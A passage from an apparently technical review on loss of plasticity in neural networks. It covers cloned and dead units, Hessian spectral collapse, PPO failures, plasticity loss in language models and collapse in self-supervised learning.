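Suppose two ReLU units have the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight a. They have the same h and s on every input, so each of the three gradients above is the same for both. They therefore stay identical after every step, however the data change. Together they act as one unit with outgoing weight 2a, so they cannot compute a function that needs two different units, such as |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

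Two units with identical incoming weights can still separate if their outgoing weights differ. If the outgoing weights are 1 and 2, the second unit's incoming weights receive twice the gradient of the first's, so the units separate as soon as they are active on an input that the network gets wrong.

### Loss-of-plasticity manifolds

Joudaki and colleagues describe frozen and copied units in one framework. They treat a network with p weights as a point in p-dimensional space, which training moves. A loss-of-plasticity manifold is a smooth surface in that space, with fewer than p dimensions, where the gradient of the loss is tangent to the surface at every point. Training by infinitely small steps never leaves such a manifold. Ordinary steps have a finite length and can leave a curved manifold, just as a straight step along the tangent of a circle ends outside the circle, but they cannot leave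 a flat one. Manifolds that meet the tangency condition for every data distribution are the most damaging, because a change of task then does not help the network leave.

The paper's main theorem identifies two flat manifolds of this kind. The first requires a set of units whose slope is zero on every input the network encounters. Their incoming weights stay constant, while all other weights can change.

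The second manifold consists of networks with cloned units. In the theorem, units are grouped into blocks, each with no internal connections and a single activation function. Each input and each output is its own block because it is not cloned. For any two connected blocks, every unit in the first must send the same total weight to the second, and every unit in the second must receive the same total weight from the first. All units in a block then have the same output and receive the same error signal on every input. All connections between two blocks therefore have equal gradients, so the totals stay equal after each step.

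Units can be clones if their weights have equal totals, a weaker condition than the identical weights that earlier analyses required. Suppose two cloned units feed two others, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 from the first unit and 0.7 and 0.3 from the second. Every unit sends and receives a total weight of 1, so the units within each pair are clones despite their unequal weights. If each block of clones contains n units, gradient descent can explore only about 1/n² of the full network's dimensions.

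The result covers stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. It also covers momentum and Adam, which keep running averages of past gradients, as long as these averages start out equal for all clones. Joudaki and colleagues say weight decay may break the symmetry, but plain weight decay multiplies all weights by the same factor, so equal totals stay equal. Weight decay can separate clones only if it affects their weights unequally, which can happen when Adam rescales the decay of each weight separately. Decay can also unfreeze a saturated tanh unit by bringing it back into its responsive range. For a fixed set of inputs, it does not revive a dead ReLU unit, because shrinking w and b by the same factor leaves the sign of w·x + b unchanged.

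### Does compression lead to freezing and cloning?

The theorem shows that networks stay on these manifolds but not how they get there. Joudaki and colleagues argue that ordinary training leads networks there by compressing their features. They call the conflict between this compression and later learning the rank-plasticity tension.

Their mathematical argument concerns the effect of an activation function on the correlations between units. Let Cᵢⱼ be the correlation between the signals entering units i and j, and assume that these signals are Gaussian. As the signals pass through the activation function, the participation ratio of their correlation matrix grows by a factor of at least

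1 + γ · Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²(1 − Cᵢⱼ²) / Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the activation function decorrelates its inputs. It is 0 for a linear unit.

For ReLU units, stronger decorrelation means more silence. If the incoming signal has mean 0 and variance 1, the theorem's formula gives:

| Bias of the ReLU unit | Decorrelation strength γ | Share of inputs on which the unit is silent |
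|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 50% |
| −1 | 0.46 | 84% |
| −2 | 0.83 | 98% |

If training favours diverse features, it may push units towards dying. The argument for cloning considers the end of training, when the rank has stopped growing. If γ is above zero, the rank stops growing only when every correlation between units is 0, 1 or −1, so any two units are either uncorrelated or copies, possibly with opposite signs.

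Neither argument shows that training must end in a trap. The theorem describes one pass through a layer, not the course of training, and uncorrelated units satisfy the final condition as well as copies do. Low rank also doesn't imply cloning. After neural collapse, the features of ten classes span only nine directions, but 128 units can still represent 128 different combinations of those directions. Such units generally receive different gradients, so training on a new task can make them less alike.

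The step from compression to cloning therefore depends on experiments. Joudaki and colleagues trained four kinds of image classifier on 40 successive tasks from Tiny ImageNet, each with five new classes and 500 training steps. As training accuracy fell, the share of dead or duplicate units rose, and the mix of the two depended on the architecture. They counted two units as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their activations was above 0.95. Two such activation vectors, scaled to equal length, can still differ by up to about 32% of that length, so many of these duplicates may be far from exact clones.

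*Can We Understand Plasticity Through Neural Collapse?* (2024) found a strong correlation between neural collapse and plasticity loss when networks could overfit the first task, but the correlation weakened as training on that task continued. In continual learning, neural collapse was absent once plasticity had declined. This is partly expected, because a network that can no longer fit its labels cannot separate its classes cleanly. The result is evidence against the idea that neural collapse keeps plasticity low, but an earlier collapse could still have started the decline.

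### Cloning experiments and escape

Joudaki and colleagues tested whether clones stay together by creating them deliberately. They trained a network for 20 passes through CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then doubled its width by copying every unit. They trained the wider network for another 500 passes, alongside the original. With stochastic gradient descent, the clones stayed together, and the wider network could still do only what the original could. Using Adam did not remove this limit. Normalisation layers, which rescale the signals entering each unit, may help prevent cloning but did not undo it.

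Random noise did separate the clones. In multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain stacks of fully connected layers, a single step with noise of relative size 0.01 was enough to start the escape, and stronger noise generally sped it up. For a doubled version of the paper's default MLP, this noise vector is about ten times as long as the gradient, because the paper's formula gives the noise on each of about a million weights a standard deviation of 0.01 times the length of the whole gradient vector. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, also left the manifold after a small perturbation but stayed near it.

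Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, also separated the clones, because two copies receive different updates whenever only one is active. But on a regression task with slowly changing inputs, where the duplicates arose naturally, dropout had mixed or even harmful effects. It is also unknown whether a network whose clones have separated can learn as well as a newly initialized one.

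A small difference between clones shrinks if the loss has positive curvature in the directions that lead off the manifold, and grows if the curvature is negative. Experiments by Joudaki and colleagues suggest that the manifolds are often unstable or shaped like saddles, which training can escape only in some directions. *SingularClip* (2026), however, describes their theory as one in which training gets trapped near stable manifolds.

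A network can stay near an unstable manifold for a long time. If the curvature is −0.01 and the step size is 0.1, a difference between two clones grows by 0.1% per step. At that rate, it takes about 14,000 steps to grow from one millionth to 1. In the 500 steps of a Tiny ImageNet task, it grows by only 65%. A learner on a fast-changing stream may therefore stay close to a manifold that it would eventually leave if the task lasted longer.

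### Stochastic collapse

The randomness of stochastic gradient descent can also trap a network. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Joudaki and colleagues, found that it attracts networks to parameter settings with duplicate or vanished units, an effect they call stochastic collapse. This can happen even where exact gradient descent would move away from those settings.

In a simple model of how this can happen, each step either increases the difference between two near-clones by 50% or reduces it by 40%, with equal probability, depending on which examples come up. The average factor is 1.05, so the expected difference grows. But one step of each kind multiplies the difference by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so after 50 steps of each kind only about 0.5% of it is left. The average stays high because the difference becomes very large in a few rare runs, while in most runs the two near-clones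 end up almost identical.

Whether noise can separate cloned units depends on its source. Noise from sampling the data affects two identical units equally, so it cannot separate them. It changes the difference between near-copies roughly in proportion to that difference, as in the model. Joudaki and colleagues instead injected independent noise into each weight, which separated even exact copies. Online learners often update on one example at a time, which makes sampling noise large. That could make them more prone to stochastic collapse, though their data would also have to produce the right pattern of growth and shrinkage.

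### Vanishing curvature

Another explanation involves the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Each of its eigenvalues is the curvature of the loss along one direction. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* attributes lost plasticity to most of these eigenvalues being near zero when the network begins a new task.

In its September 2025 version, the paper calls a network τ-trainable on task τ if the rank of its Hessian at the start of that task is at least ρ_τ, a threshold that depends on the task. Being τ-trainable is meant to be necessary for successful training but not sufficient. For a network with one hidden layer, the paper proves that

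rank(H) ≤ P − k(I + O + 1)

where P is the number of weights and biases, k the number of dead units, I the number of inputs and O the number of outputs. Each dead unit takes its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights out of use. In a digit classifier with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, P is 79,510 and each dead unit lowers the bound by 795, so 50 dead units cut it in half. The bound does not show that the network will fail, because a network with 50 working units may be large enough for the task.

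A later version of the paper explains why small eigenvalues slow learning. It approximates the network as linear in its weights around their values at the start of a task. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the network's predictions with respect to its weights, and let G = JJᵀ. For squared error with step size η, the part of the error along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ shrinks after K steps by the factor

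(1 − ηλ)^K

With η = 0.1 and K = 1,000, gradient descent removes almost all of the error along a direction with eigenvalue 0.1, but only 1% of the error along a direction with eigenvalue 0.0001. Reducing the error along a direction to 0.1% of its original size requires an eigenvalue of about 0.07. The network can learn the new task in the available time only if most of its initial error lies along directions with eigenvalues at least this large, or if that error is already small.

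A network can have nearly full effective rank and still learn nothing. In a construction by Wang and colleagues, such a network's entire error lies along a direction whose eigenvalue is zero. Its features are diverse, but not in the way the new labels require.

The main evidence for the spectral account comes from Continual ImageNet, a long series of tasks that each require telling two classes of photographs apart. After 100 tasks, the Hessian still had many eigenvalues well away from zero, but by task 1,400 most were close to zero. Networks reached about 80% accuracy only when at least half the eigenvalues exceeded 0.1 in absolute value at the start of a task. That threshold comes from these same results, so they do not test it independently.

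A second experiment used Permuted MNIST, in which each task rearranges the pixels of handwritten digits in a new fixed order. This leaves the similarity between any two images unchanged, and the paper proves that every permutation is therefore equally easy for a fresh, infinitely wide linearised network. If later tasks go worse, the cause must be what earlier training did to the network. In a linearised network with 1,000 hidden units, accuracy correlated with the number of usable directions across tasks.

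The paper also reports an intervention on the Hessian spectrum using L2-ER, a regulariser that penalises large weights and rewards a high effective rank. Both the spectrum and the ability to learn declined without L2-ER but were preserved with it. Rewarding effective rank alone failed in all four test environments. These results make the link between the spectrum and learning less likely to be a coincidence, but L2-ER also changes the weights and features, so its effect on the Hessian may not be what preserved learning. The paper describes its causal claim as empirical.

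A loss can have low curvature and still have a large gradient. A loss that falls in a straight line has no curvature, yet gradient descent makes steady progress on it. If a two-class classifier with logistic loss gives the wrong class a probability of 0.999, the gradient with respect to its output score is 0.999 in size, while the curvature is only about 0.001. A low-rank Hessian at the start of a task may therefore partly reflect a network that is confidently wrong, and such a network may still learn quickly.

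### Too little and too much sensitivity

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Plasticity Loss in Deep Continual Learning*, distinguish two types of plasticity loss that have opposite causes. They use finite-time Lyapunov exponents, which measure how quickly small differences grow or shrink over a limited number of steps. For a network with L layers, one can write such an exponent as

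(1/L) · ln(difference after L layers / difference at the input)

If each layer halves a small difference, the exponent is about −0.69, and ten layers shrink the difference to about a thousandth of its original size. Doubling at each layer gives an exponent of about 0.69, and the difference grows about a thousandfold over ten layers.

In type 1, the exponents are strongly negative, the representation collapses, and the network can no longer fit new data. In type 2, the exponents are strongly positive. The network still fits its training data well, but it responds chaotically to small input changes, so its test accuracy falls. Training accuracy therefore helps tell the two types apart.

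Type 1 resembles the other accounts, since features that hardly vary between inputs give the prediction layer little information for telling inputs apart. Type 2 fits them less easily, because its gradients still reduce the training error and its representation need not have collapsed. If this division is right, researchers who measure only test accuracy could mistake chaotic responses for lost features, and restoring rank would not help in those cases.

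### Which explanation predicts later learning?

The manifold and spectral accounts partly describe the same damage. Dead units cap the rank of the Hessian, and cloned units contribute identical columns to J, which lowers the rank of G. But the accounts differ on other failures. A network with no dead or cloned units can still learn slowly because its eigenvalues are small. Conversely, cloned units on an unstable manifold may have substantial negative curvature, which adds to the Hessian's rank even though exact gradient descent cannot use it.

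Joudaki and colleagues link the traps to networks that change their features substantially during training, and expect networks that stay close to their initial weights to avoid the traps. The linearised analysis behind the spectral account, by contrast, assumes that J barely changes during a task, so it can explain why a network is slow at the start of a new task but not how earlier tasks made it slow.

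Wang and colleagues tested how well such measures predict learning. They trained small networks on a slowly changing regression problem and on Permuted MNIST, saving copies along the way. For each pair of copies, they checked whether a measure correctly predicted which would have the larger relative drop in loss on a new task. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Measure | Regression, 1 step | Regression, 100 steps | Permuted MNIST, 1 step | Permuted MNIST, 100 steps |
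|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of the features | 69.8% | 70.4% | 85.8% | 87.3% |
| Rank of the Hessian | 73.4% | 74.6% | 82.1% | 71.7% |
| Share of active units | 67.1% | 67.9% | 34.6% | 39.1% |
| Optimisation readiness | 98.7% | 97.7% | 90.6% | 89.9% |

Wang and colleagues propose a measure called optimisation readiness, which multiplies the squared size of the new task's gradient, relative to the loss, by the share of the gradient estimate that is signal rather than sampling noise. This measure is closely tied to the drop in loss it predicts, so its success is less surprising than the weakness of the other measures. On Permuted MNIST, the copies with more active units usually learned less, so dead units cannot be the main explanation there. The Hessian's rank, which Wang and colleagues only approximated on that task, predicted learning over 100 steps less well than the features'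 effective rank did.

*A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* similarly finds that, in networks trained with Adam, Hessian rank, gradient size and other single indicators do not reliably predict when learning will stall. It combines two limits calculated for each layer, one based on gradient noise and the other on how erratically the curvature changes. Neither limit counts features, so learning in these networks can stall for reasons that a measure of representation collapse would miss.

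## How much does collapse cost in trained networks?

The measured harm ranges from complete failure in some reinforcement-learning agents to slightly slower learning in small language models, with image classifiers in between. Most experiments test how well a network learns new data and record the state of its features separately. The two often get worse together, but no measure of the features has tracked the loss of learning in every network.

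### Two thousand image tasks

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) introduced Continual ImageNet, a long stream of two-class tasks. In each task, a network trained on 600 small images from each class. After 250 passes, the researchers tested it on 200 new images, then trained it on the next pair of classes without resetting its hidden layers. The pairs came in random order, so later tasks were no harder on average than earlier ones, and a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

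Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, so the error rate more than doubled. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the work, reports early accuracy of up to 88%. Chance moves a test score on 200 images by about three percentage points, but the team averaged over 30 runs and, for the long series, over 50 tasks at a time. The step size affected when the decline began. With the largest step size shown, accuracy was best on the first two tasks and then fell below that of a linear classifier. With smaller step sizes, accuracy improved at first and ended only slightly above the linear classifier's.

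The researchers set the output layer's weights to zero at every change of task, so the decline must come from damage to the layers that compute the features. The reset also signals that the task has changed, which a real stream would not do, and the researchers left it out of their other experiments. A linear classifier has no hidden layers, so the reset makes it start afresh on each task. After 2,000 tasks, the deep network therefore did about as well as a new linear classifier that works directly on the pixels.

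Dohare and colleagues studied the network's internal changes on Permuted MNIST, using 800 tasks of 60,000 digit images each. The network saw every image once per task, one at a time. Its accuracy rose over the first tasks and then fell steadily. With a step size of 0.01, up to 25% of its units were dead after 800 tasks. Its weights had grown and the effective rank of its features had dropped. Networks with 100 to 10,000 units per layer all lost some accuracy over 150 tasks, and the smaller ones lost the most. The decline also appeared when the pixel order changed only once every million images.

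These accuracies are averages over a whole task, including the period right after a switch. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) warns that such an average can suggest a loss of plasticity where there is none. In one of its experiments, a regularised network reached the same error at the end of every task, but its average error rose because it started each new task from a worse position. If the error on the first tenth of a task rises from 30% to 50% and later errors stay the same, the average error rises by two points, although the network ends up just as accurate. The ImageNet result avoids this problem because it uses only accuracy at the end of each task.

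Neither stream includes a comparison with a fresh network of the same design. Dohare and colleagues made one using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained an 18-layer network on five classes, then ten, and so on up to 100, with 200 passes through all the available data at each stage. The old classes stayed in the training set, so forgetting played little part. At each stage, they also trained a new network on the same classes. The continuing network was better at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes. With all 100, its accuracy was 5% lower than the new network's, despite 4,000 passes of training compared with 200. More of its units were almost always inactive, and its features used fewer directions. Its training already included batch normalisation and weight decay, so the loss was not due to a lack of standard methods.

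### Fixed and changing labels

None of these streams has a control in which the same network trains for as long on unchanging data. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* includes such a control on CIFAR-10, comparing a network trained with fixed labels to another whose labels were shuffled every 20 passes through the data. With fixed labels, few units became dormant and the effective rank rose. With shuffled labels, the training loss oscillated, more units became dormant and the effective rank fell.

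The images stayed the same throughout, so changing the targets is enough to damage features. The paper defines a shuffle as a renaming of the ten classes, so all images of one class still share a label. The same features would have worked after every shuffle, with the prediction layer's ten outputs reordered. Gradient descent changed the features anyway, and the effective rank fell although the task never needed fewer directions.

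The experiment was meant as an illustration and averages only three runs. It shows damage to the features but not how much that damage hurts performance, because it does not separately test how well the two networks learn something new.

### When agents fail completely

Collapse reduces performance most in reinforcement learning, where an agent's data depend on its own behaviour. Many of the experiments use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that trains a policy network to assign a probability to each action. The agent collects data with its current policy, makes several passes of gradient updates over them, and then repeats the process with the updated policy.

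Dohare and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk. When they changed the friction of the floor every two million time steps, the robot walked well until the first change and then got worse and worse. When they kept the friction constant, average reward rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant, and its features had lost rank. The agent's own changing behaviour was therefore enough to cause the failure.

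In *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), Moalla, Miele and colleagues examined the policy network's features in six Atari games and four simulated-robot tasks, running each setting five times. They defined the rank as the number of directions that hold 99% of the features' variance. The rank fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight combinations of robot task and unit type (ReLU or tanh). Performance collapsed in three games and three robot tasks, so in at least two games the rank fell without a collapse in performance. More passes over each batch of data made the collapse happen earlier.

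In the fully collapsed agents, all the units in the last hidden layer were dead, so the output depended only on the bias terms, and the policy chose actions with the same nearly uniform probabilities in every situation. Sokar and colleagues had removed dormant units from game-playing agents without affecting their scores, so a network can apparently function with many inactive units, but not when all of them are inactive.

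PPO has a safeguard that is meant to prevent sudden changes. It compares the new probability of each action with the old one, and once their ratio has moved too far in the rewarded direction, that sample stops contributing to the gradient. This limit, called a trust region, applies to each sample separately, so it relies on an update for one state having little effect on others, which is no longer true when features collapse.

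Suppose only one unit is still active, with value 1 in state x and 3 in state y. The agent has two actions and picks the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−dh)), where h is the unit's value and d is the difference between the two actions' output weights. At d = 0, this probability is 0.5 in both states. Suppose also that the first action was better than expected in both states, and that an update may raise its probability by at most 20%, to 0.6. State y reaches 0.6 at d ≈ 0.14, and its samples stop contributing. But samples from state x keep increasing d until it reaches 0.41, which raises the probability in state y to 0.77. If x and y had separate features, both probabilities would have stayed within the limit.

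Moalla and colleagues found the same breakdown in the Atari runs. While the rank was high, it had no clear relation to how far the probability ratios went outside their limits. Around the collapse, when the rank had fallen to single digits, some ratios fell far below the lower limit. Poor features thus weaken the safeguard, and the larger policy changes that follow can damage the features further.

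The collapsed agents did not recover. To test their ability to learn, Moalla and colleagues took copies of the policy network saved during the agents' training, and trained each copy for a fixed time to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised network. The remaining error was larger for copies saved later and rose sharply around the collapse, so the agents lost their ability to learn at about the same time as their features and performance.

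An intervention suggests that the features are part of the cause of the collapse in performance. When Moalla and colleagues penalised changes in the signals entering the hidden units, the rank stayed higher and performance no longer collapsed in two of the games. But the penalty also restrains the policy directly, so the higher rank may not be the whole reason for the improvement. They limit their causal claim mainly to the period around the collapse. Their networks were small and had no normalisation layers or weight decay.

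How often rewards arrive also matters. PPO trains a policy network and a value network, which predicts future reward, and the two can share hidden layers. Sharing helped in the game Phoenix, which gives frequent rewards, but became harmful when the researchers hid 90% of the rewards at random. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the shared features collapsed completely, and the policy's performance collapsed as a result.

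### Language models and the onset law

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured a much smaller effect in GPT-style language models. They used the eight-language stream and the Vietnamese test described earlier, with five billion tokens per task. The eight models have between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting the table that turns tokens into vectors. Each model's score is the area under its error curve on Vietnamese, so a lower score means faster learning. They reset the optimiser at the start of each task, so outdated running averages can't be the cause of any slower learning.

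All eight models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The larger ones first became faster, because training on other languages helped. The 53M model's score improved by 0.5% before it began to worsen, and the 314M model's by more than 1.5%. These changes are small, and the choice of language just before Vietnamese also affected the score. For the 5M model it made a difference of 1.7%, with English the most helpful and Russian the least. To reduce this noise, the researchers used only the tests that followed Chinese, German and Russian, which help to a similar degree, and averaged three successive scores. They defined the onset of plasticity loss as the lowest point of the resulting curve.

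The onset came later in larger models. The fitted law is

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

where T is the number of tasks before the onset and P the number of parameters.

| Model | Measured onset, in tasks | Onset from the law |
|---|---|---|
| 5M | 6 | 4 |
| 12M | 6 | 9 |
| 27M | 16 | 19 |
| 39M | 18 | 25 |
| 53M | 54 | 32 |
| 83M | 54 | 46 |
| 106M | 62 | 56 |
| 314M | 118 | 138 |

According to the law, doubling a model's size multiplies the onset time of plasticity loss by 2^0.8269, or about 1.77. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that adding parameters delays plasticity loss with diminishing returns. But the exponent has a standard error of 0.10, so it is only 1.7 standard errors below 1. Eight models are too few to rule out an onset time that grows in proportion to size.

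For a model with one billion parameters, P^0.8269 is about 2.77 × 10⁷, so the law gives an onset of about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the study had less than a third as many parameters. A standard 95% interval around the power-law fit, calculated from the eight onsets, runs from about 150 to 850 tasks at that size. The estimate also depends on the type of curve fitted. A straight line through the same data gives 372 tasks, and a logarithmic curve gives 127. When the researchers left out each model in turn and predicted its onset from the others, the power law had the smallest typical error, at 18 tasks, compared with 25 for the logarithmic curve and 31 for the straight line.

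Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compare the extrapolation with results from Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), who found that one-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than two trillion tokens of training. Seven-billion-parameter models showed no consistent sign of this after two trillion tokens, and the law predicts onset at about nine trillion. These results agree with the extrapolation, but its interval is so wide that many other results would have too. The comparison is also loose because Springer and colleagues trained on unchanging data and measured performance after fine-tuning.

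Two features of the design could also delay the onset in larger models. First, the onset is the point where lost plasticity starts to outweigh the help from other languages, and larger models get more of that help. Second, larger models trained with smaller learning rates (0.001 for the 314M model and 0.003 for the 5M model), and in the ImageNet experiments the learning rate affected when the decline began. A model past the onset learns worse than it did at its best, but it may still learn at least as well as a fresh one.

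### Plasticity loss without drift

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained the three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages. These models lost plasticity too, and the larger ones again lost it later. After 475 billion tokens, the 27M model learned Vietnamese more slowly than it had in its first test. In the changing stream, it reached that point after 320 billion tokens. Its plasticity began to decline much earlier in that stream, after 16 tasks (80 billion tokens), but it had to lose what it had gained from other languages before it became slower than in its first test.

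The comparison suggests that abrupt changes speed up the loss but aren't necessary for it. However, the first test came after 5 billion tokens with the constant mixture and after a full cycle of 40 billion in the changing stream. At 5 billion tokens, a model has had less time to benefit from other languages, so its first score is probably easier to beat, and the model may take longer to fall back to that level. This difference could account for some of the gap between 320 and 475 billion tokens.

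In the CIFAR-10 experiment, features stayed healthy under fixed labels, but the experiment did not measure the network's ability to learn. The language models trained on constant data declined only after very long training, so the two results may not conflict. The language-model result means that i.i.d. sampling alone does not protect a network's ability to learn. When the data keep changing, losing that ability is also a practical problem, because the network has to keep learning.

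### Do the measures track the loss?

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for an internal measure that would reliably reveal plasticity loss in the models, but found none. Of the three models they examined most closely, the 12M model lost the most plasticity. Its share of dormant units did not rise after the fifth cycle, even though its learning kept getting worse. By contrast, more than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53M model were dormant, as were nearly 80% of those in one layer of the 106M model.

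Weight size was no better a guide. Weights grew over the first seven cycles in the 53M model while learning improved, but they shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles in the 106M model while learning got worse. The researchers also measured attention heads, which select the earlier tokens that matter for a prediction. Heads that focused on very few tokens became more common in the 53M model and rarer in the 106M model. Heads that spread their attention almost evenly increased before the onset in the 106M model but after it in the 12M model. The study does not report the effective rank, so it doesn't show whether the models' features lost directions as learning slowed.

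Wang and colleagues review similar failures in earlier experiments. Lyle and colleagues (2023) found that the size and rank of the weights, the number of dead units and the rank of the features relate to plasticity differently in different settings. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* describes cases where weight size, dormancy or feature rank is misleading. Wang and colleagues add proofs to these experimental counterexamples, but only for measures of rank.

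Besides the two-class construction described earlier, they give one for regression in which the features have high rank but lack the one distinction the task requires. The output weights are again zero. Of 100 inputs, only two have non-zero labels, 1 and −1, and those two have identical features. The network never learns to separate them, although the effective rank of its features is 98.

The choice of baseline also affects what a measure has to predict. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, networks became better at learning new tasks before they became worse. Dohare and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in accuracy. A falling rank could therefore accompany better learning early in a stream and worse learning later, so we can infer little from a single measurement of rank without testing the network directly on new data.

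### Are deployed language models exposed?

A network can lose plasticity after deployment only if it continues to train. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the online AI publication Transformer, reported that developers freeze the weights of frontier language models at deployment. Praising or correcting a chatbot therefore does not change its weights. A chatbot that seems to remember earlier conversations reads notes from a separate database. Text that such a model receives in use can cause errors in its output without collapsing its features.

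Developers can also give a model new information by letting it search documents, placing long texts in its input, or training small extra layers on top of the frozen network. According to Transformer, the extra layers work for small updates but not for large changes in skill. For those, developers train a new model on the old and new data together, which Dohare and colleagues say can cost millions of dollars each time for a large language model. Collapse is only partly responsible for this expense, because developers also retrain to avoid forgetting.

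The remaining risk is in training before release. Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, then on smaller, more specialised data, and often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, commonly using PPO. The data change between these stages, and during reinforcement learning they also change with the model's behaviour. The study by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues covers models only up to 314 million parameters and does not include reinforcement learning, so it does not show how much plasticity a frontier model loses during training.

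Some designs would let a model keep learning while it is in use. Transformer describes one of these, Google's Titans architecture, which pairs a frozen main network with a small memory module that updates its own weights when the input is surprising. Freezing protects the main network's features from drift in the input, but the memory module is exposed to all the risks of online learning.

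## Do the anti-collapse terms of self-supervised learning hold on a stream?

Self-supervised methods learn features from unlabelled data, but their basic training task would collapse those features if nothing prevented it. Most terms that prevent collapse assume that each training batch resembles the whole dataset. On a correlated stream, a batch may come from a single scene, and a term that protects features on shuffled data can favour features that don't distinguish between scenes. In one study, a standard method learned almost nothing from continuous video until the researchers mixed varied older frames into its batches. The study measured how useful the features were, not their rank, so collapse is only one possible explanation.

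### Why matching two views has a trivial solution

A joint-embedding method shows a network f two views of each input, such as two crops of a photograph or two nearby frames of a video, and trains it to give both the same features. For views x and x′, the loss is

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

averaged over all inputs. A network that outputs the same vector for every input has a loss of zero, the lowest possible value. Supervised learning with fixed labels avoids this problem because a constant output cannot match different labels.

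Contrastive methods such as SimCLR add other images to the comparison. If z and z′ are the features of the two views, the loss is

−log( exp(sim(z, z′)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(z, zₖ)/τ) )

where sim measures similarity, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over the matching view and the other images. With constant features, all the terms are equal, so the loss for 256 candidates is log 256, or about 5.5. Features that tell the images apart bring it much lower. This excludes complete collapse but not dimensional collapse, which Jing and colleagues found in SimCLR itself.

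BYOL and SimSiam use only views of the same image. They pass one view's features through a small prediction head and compare the result with the other view's features. A stop-gradient treats this target as a constant, so training moves the prediction towards the target and not the reverse. In BYOL, the target comes from a second network whose weights are a slowly updated moving average of the first network's weights. If the average keeps 99% of its old value at each step, it covers roughly the last 100 steps. A constant output still has zero loss under both methods, so they can work only by keeping training from reaching it.

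VICReg penalises collapsed features directly. Leaving out the weights on the two terms, its penalty is

Σⱼ max(0, 1 − sⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

where sⱼ is the standard deviation of feature j within the batch and Cᵢⱼ is the covariance of features i and j. The first term adds 1 for every constant feature. The second discourages features from copying each other.

### Frustration and stop-gradient

Yao and colleagues built a minimal model to explain when matching leads to collapse. They leave out the network and let training move the feature vectors directly. Each class has a learned label vector vᵢ, and the loss is the squared distance between vᵢ and the feature vectors of the class's samples. A constant solution exists, but if each sample belongs to one class, training does not move toward it. Each class settles at its own point, and the classes generally stay apart.

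Collapse begins when some samples cannot be fitted consistently, which the paper calls frustration. Noisy labels or a network that is too limited could cause it. In the model, a fraction r of the samples match all classes at once. Each of these samples settles at v̄, the average of the label vectors, and pulls every label vector towards it. At rest, each label vector is the average of the samples matched to it:

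vᵢ = (1 − r)vᵢ + r·v̄

For any r above zero, this requires vᵢ = v̄, so all the classes end up at the same point.

The collapse is slow if r is small. Samples approach their labels at a rate γ, while the classes approach each other at a rate of about γr. With r = 0.05, the classes therefore take about 20 times as long to merge as the samples take to reach their labels. Yao and colleagues saw a similar two-stage pattern when they trained image classifiers with learned label vectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training accuracy rose quickly and then fell, but the loss kept decreasing, so the collapse could not be detected from the loss alone.

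A prediction head with stop-gradient changes where training can end. Suppose the vectors have one dimension and the head multiplies them by a number w. Let uᵢ be the position of an ordinary sample of class i and s that of a frustrated sample. At rest,

w·uᵢ = vᵢ

w·s = v̄

w·vᵢ = (1 − r)uᵢ + r·s

Multiplying the last equation by w and inserting the first two gives

w²vᵢ = (1 − r)vᵢ + r·v̄

One solution is w² = 1, with all classes at the same point. The other is w² = 1 − r, with v̄ = 0 and the individual vᵢ free to differ. With r = 0.1, the head shrinks its input by about 5%, which exactly offsets the pull of the frustrated samples. If gradients also flow through the targets, separated classes would require

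4w²/(1 + w²)² = 1/(1 − r)

The left side is at most 1 and the right side is always greater than 1, so only the collapsed solution remains. The head therefore prevents collapse only when used with stop-gradient.

In higher dimensions, classes can merge along some directions and stay apart along others, so stop-gradient does not guarantee full rank. On MNIST, the smallest distance between label vectors levelled off with stop-gradient and kept falling without it. This result comes from a single run of 200 passes through the data, and the paper notes that rare collapses can still occur, especially in longer runs.

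The paper's simplest trained network also shows that classes can move closer together without losing the distinctions between them. A linear network that can't fit its targets exactly can reduce the loss by scaling all vectors down together. This shrinks the distances between classes but preserves their relative positions, and therefore the effective rank.

All these experiments use fixed data. In the model, a higher share of conflicting samples speeds up the collapse, so a method without stop-gradient should be at greater risk on a stream with more of them. The analysis does not cover data that change before training reaches one of the separated solutions.

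### LeJEPA's Gaussian target

In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) propose replacing stop-gradients, slow target networks and similar devices with a single penalty. They argue that the features should follow an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction. A collapsed representation cannot have this distribution.

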